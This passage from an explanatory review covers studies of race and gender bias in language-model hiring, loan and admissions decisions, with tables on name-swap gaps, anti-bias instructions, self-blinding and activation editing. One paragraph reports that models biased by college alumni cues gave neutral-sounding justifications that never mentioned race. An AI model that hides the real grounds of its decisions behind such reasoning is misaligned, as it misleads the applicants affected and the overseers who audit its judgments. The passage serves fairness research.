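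The table gives the gap in "yes" answers in percentage points for five of the models. Positive numbers favour White or male names.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White names. Its gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large US employers in a field experiment. Each of the 13 later models either favoured Black names or showed no clear gap. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues think the reversal comes from changes in how companies train models after pretraining, but they didn't test this, and only one of their models predates 2024.

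The averages understate how often a name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B made different decisions for the two candidates in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. The reported gap implies that about 2,180 of these split decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name. Among the later models, the lowest count of split decisions was 547. Some splits may be reactions to particular names rather than to race, since the two candidates in each pair had different names. But the average gap can be small even when many decisions depend on the name, just as effects in opposite directions can cancel under the interventional definition of proxy discrimination.

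A name swap also can't detect effects of race that reach the decision other than through the name. If an auditor changed the neighbourhood score in a loan file but left savings unchanged, the prediction R = X wouldn't change, even though it differs between groups by 1.5 for each unit of A. Similarly, swapping names on a résumé can't show whether a model scores applicants higher for schools and jobs that one group had less access to, or infers race from the rest of the résumé.

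Results for names may not hold for other cues to the same group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, which used 14.8 million prompts and found that both the size and direction of the measured bias varied with the cue. It also describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which applications for jobs, loans and medical triage differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants mattered about as much as their demographics.

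### Telling a model to ignore race

Instructing a language model not to discriminate can fail when the prompt includes realistic hiring details. Earlier studies found that such instructions worked, but their prompts left out much of the context of a real hiring decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, real résumés with different names and four versions of an anti-bias instruction. The models showed little bias with simple prompts. When the prompts contained a company's name and a description of its culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

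Karvonen and Marks found that language models still became biased when résumés had no names. They added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly White one, such as nearby Georgetown. The models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, and gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't mention race.

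Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared a model's answers with those it gives when the prompt omits a person's race and gender. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in eight versions covering four races and two genders, plus a version that mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers with and without this information, measured in the logarithm of the odds of "yes". A distance of 1.34 means the odds changed by a factor of nearly four.

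| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Most instructions reduced the average differences between groups, and the last one left no significant difference. But the reductions came partly from a change in how often the models answered yes overall, so equal averages didn't mean that the information had no effect on their answers.

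The method that worked was letting each model send the question, without race and gender, to a fresh copy of itself. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. Their answers were then closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and no significant group differences remained. The method doesn't change the model, so its abilities are unaffected, but each decision takes extra computing.

In this part of the experiment, the researchers had prepared the blind question. The models were less dependable when they had to prepare it themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself in only 24% of cases, and a third of its questions still contained a gendered pronoun.

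The blind copy is an unaware predictor, so it can still use proxies for race and gender. Christian and Mazor stated race and gender outright in their scenarios, so deleting a few words was enough to hide them. The anonymous résumés that Karvonen and Marks used would still include a college name, such as Howard or Georgetown, from which a copy could infer race.

### Editing the model's internal representations

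A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept such as race. Karvonen and Marks find the race direction by comparing average activations for texts about Black and White people, and they find a gender direction the same way. While the model is running, they set every activation's position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. For example, if texts about one group average 3 and texts about the other average 1, they set the position to 2 for every text.

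This edit resembles predicting with the protected attribute set to a typical value, except that the attribute is the model's internal representation of someone's race. The cue that produced the representation therefore matters less. The edit greatly reduced the bias caused by college names, even though Karvonen and Marks had used unrelated, artificial texts to find the directions to edit.

In the realistic hiring tests, the edit usually reduced the differences in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B but by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3. In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. The method requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open models. None of these is among the strongest models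 available at the end of 2026. A company that buys access to a closed model would have to rely on its developer to make the edit.

In other experiments, edits transferred less well between tasks. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) looked for the part of a model's activations that represents race in university admissions and in hiring. For the model Gemma, editing the part found with admissions decisions reduced bias in hiring almost as well as editing the part found with hiring decisions. But swapping one applicant's representation of race for another's is a more exact test of whether the model uses the same representation in both tasks, and this edit transferred poorly. In other tests, averaging over race helped with admissions, but every method failed for hiring.

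Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a model can lose its stereotypes and still recognize, for example, that a name is typically Hispanic. They had Gemma-2-9B match names and occupations with races, genders or levels of education. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text. Shan and Mueller then switched off the features that contributed most to the model's answers.

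Switching off the features behind a language model's answers about names and race reduced its racial stereotyping of occupations by 34% and its accuracy at recognizing race from names by 2%. The same approach reduced gender stereotyping by only 6%, with no loss of accuracy. When the model matched occupations with education levels, the approach increased the distance between its answers and official US figures by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "bachelor's degree" for almost everything. Switching off features chosen by their correlation with education levels reduced that distance by 31%, but slightly increased racial stereotyping.

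The effect on racial stereotyping also varied by occupation. Stereotyping fell for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters. This was a word-matching task, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to decisions about real applicants. But Shan and Mueller found that the model's most influential features responded mainly to formal, technical and academic language and not to any mention of race or gender, so much of the stereotyping inside the model also depended on proxies.
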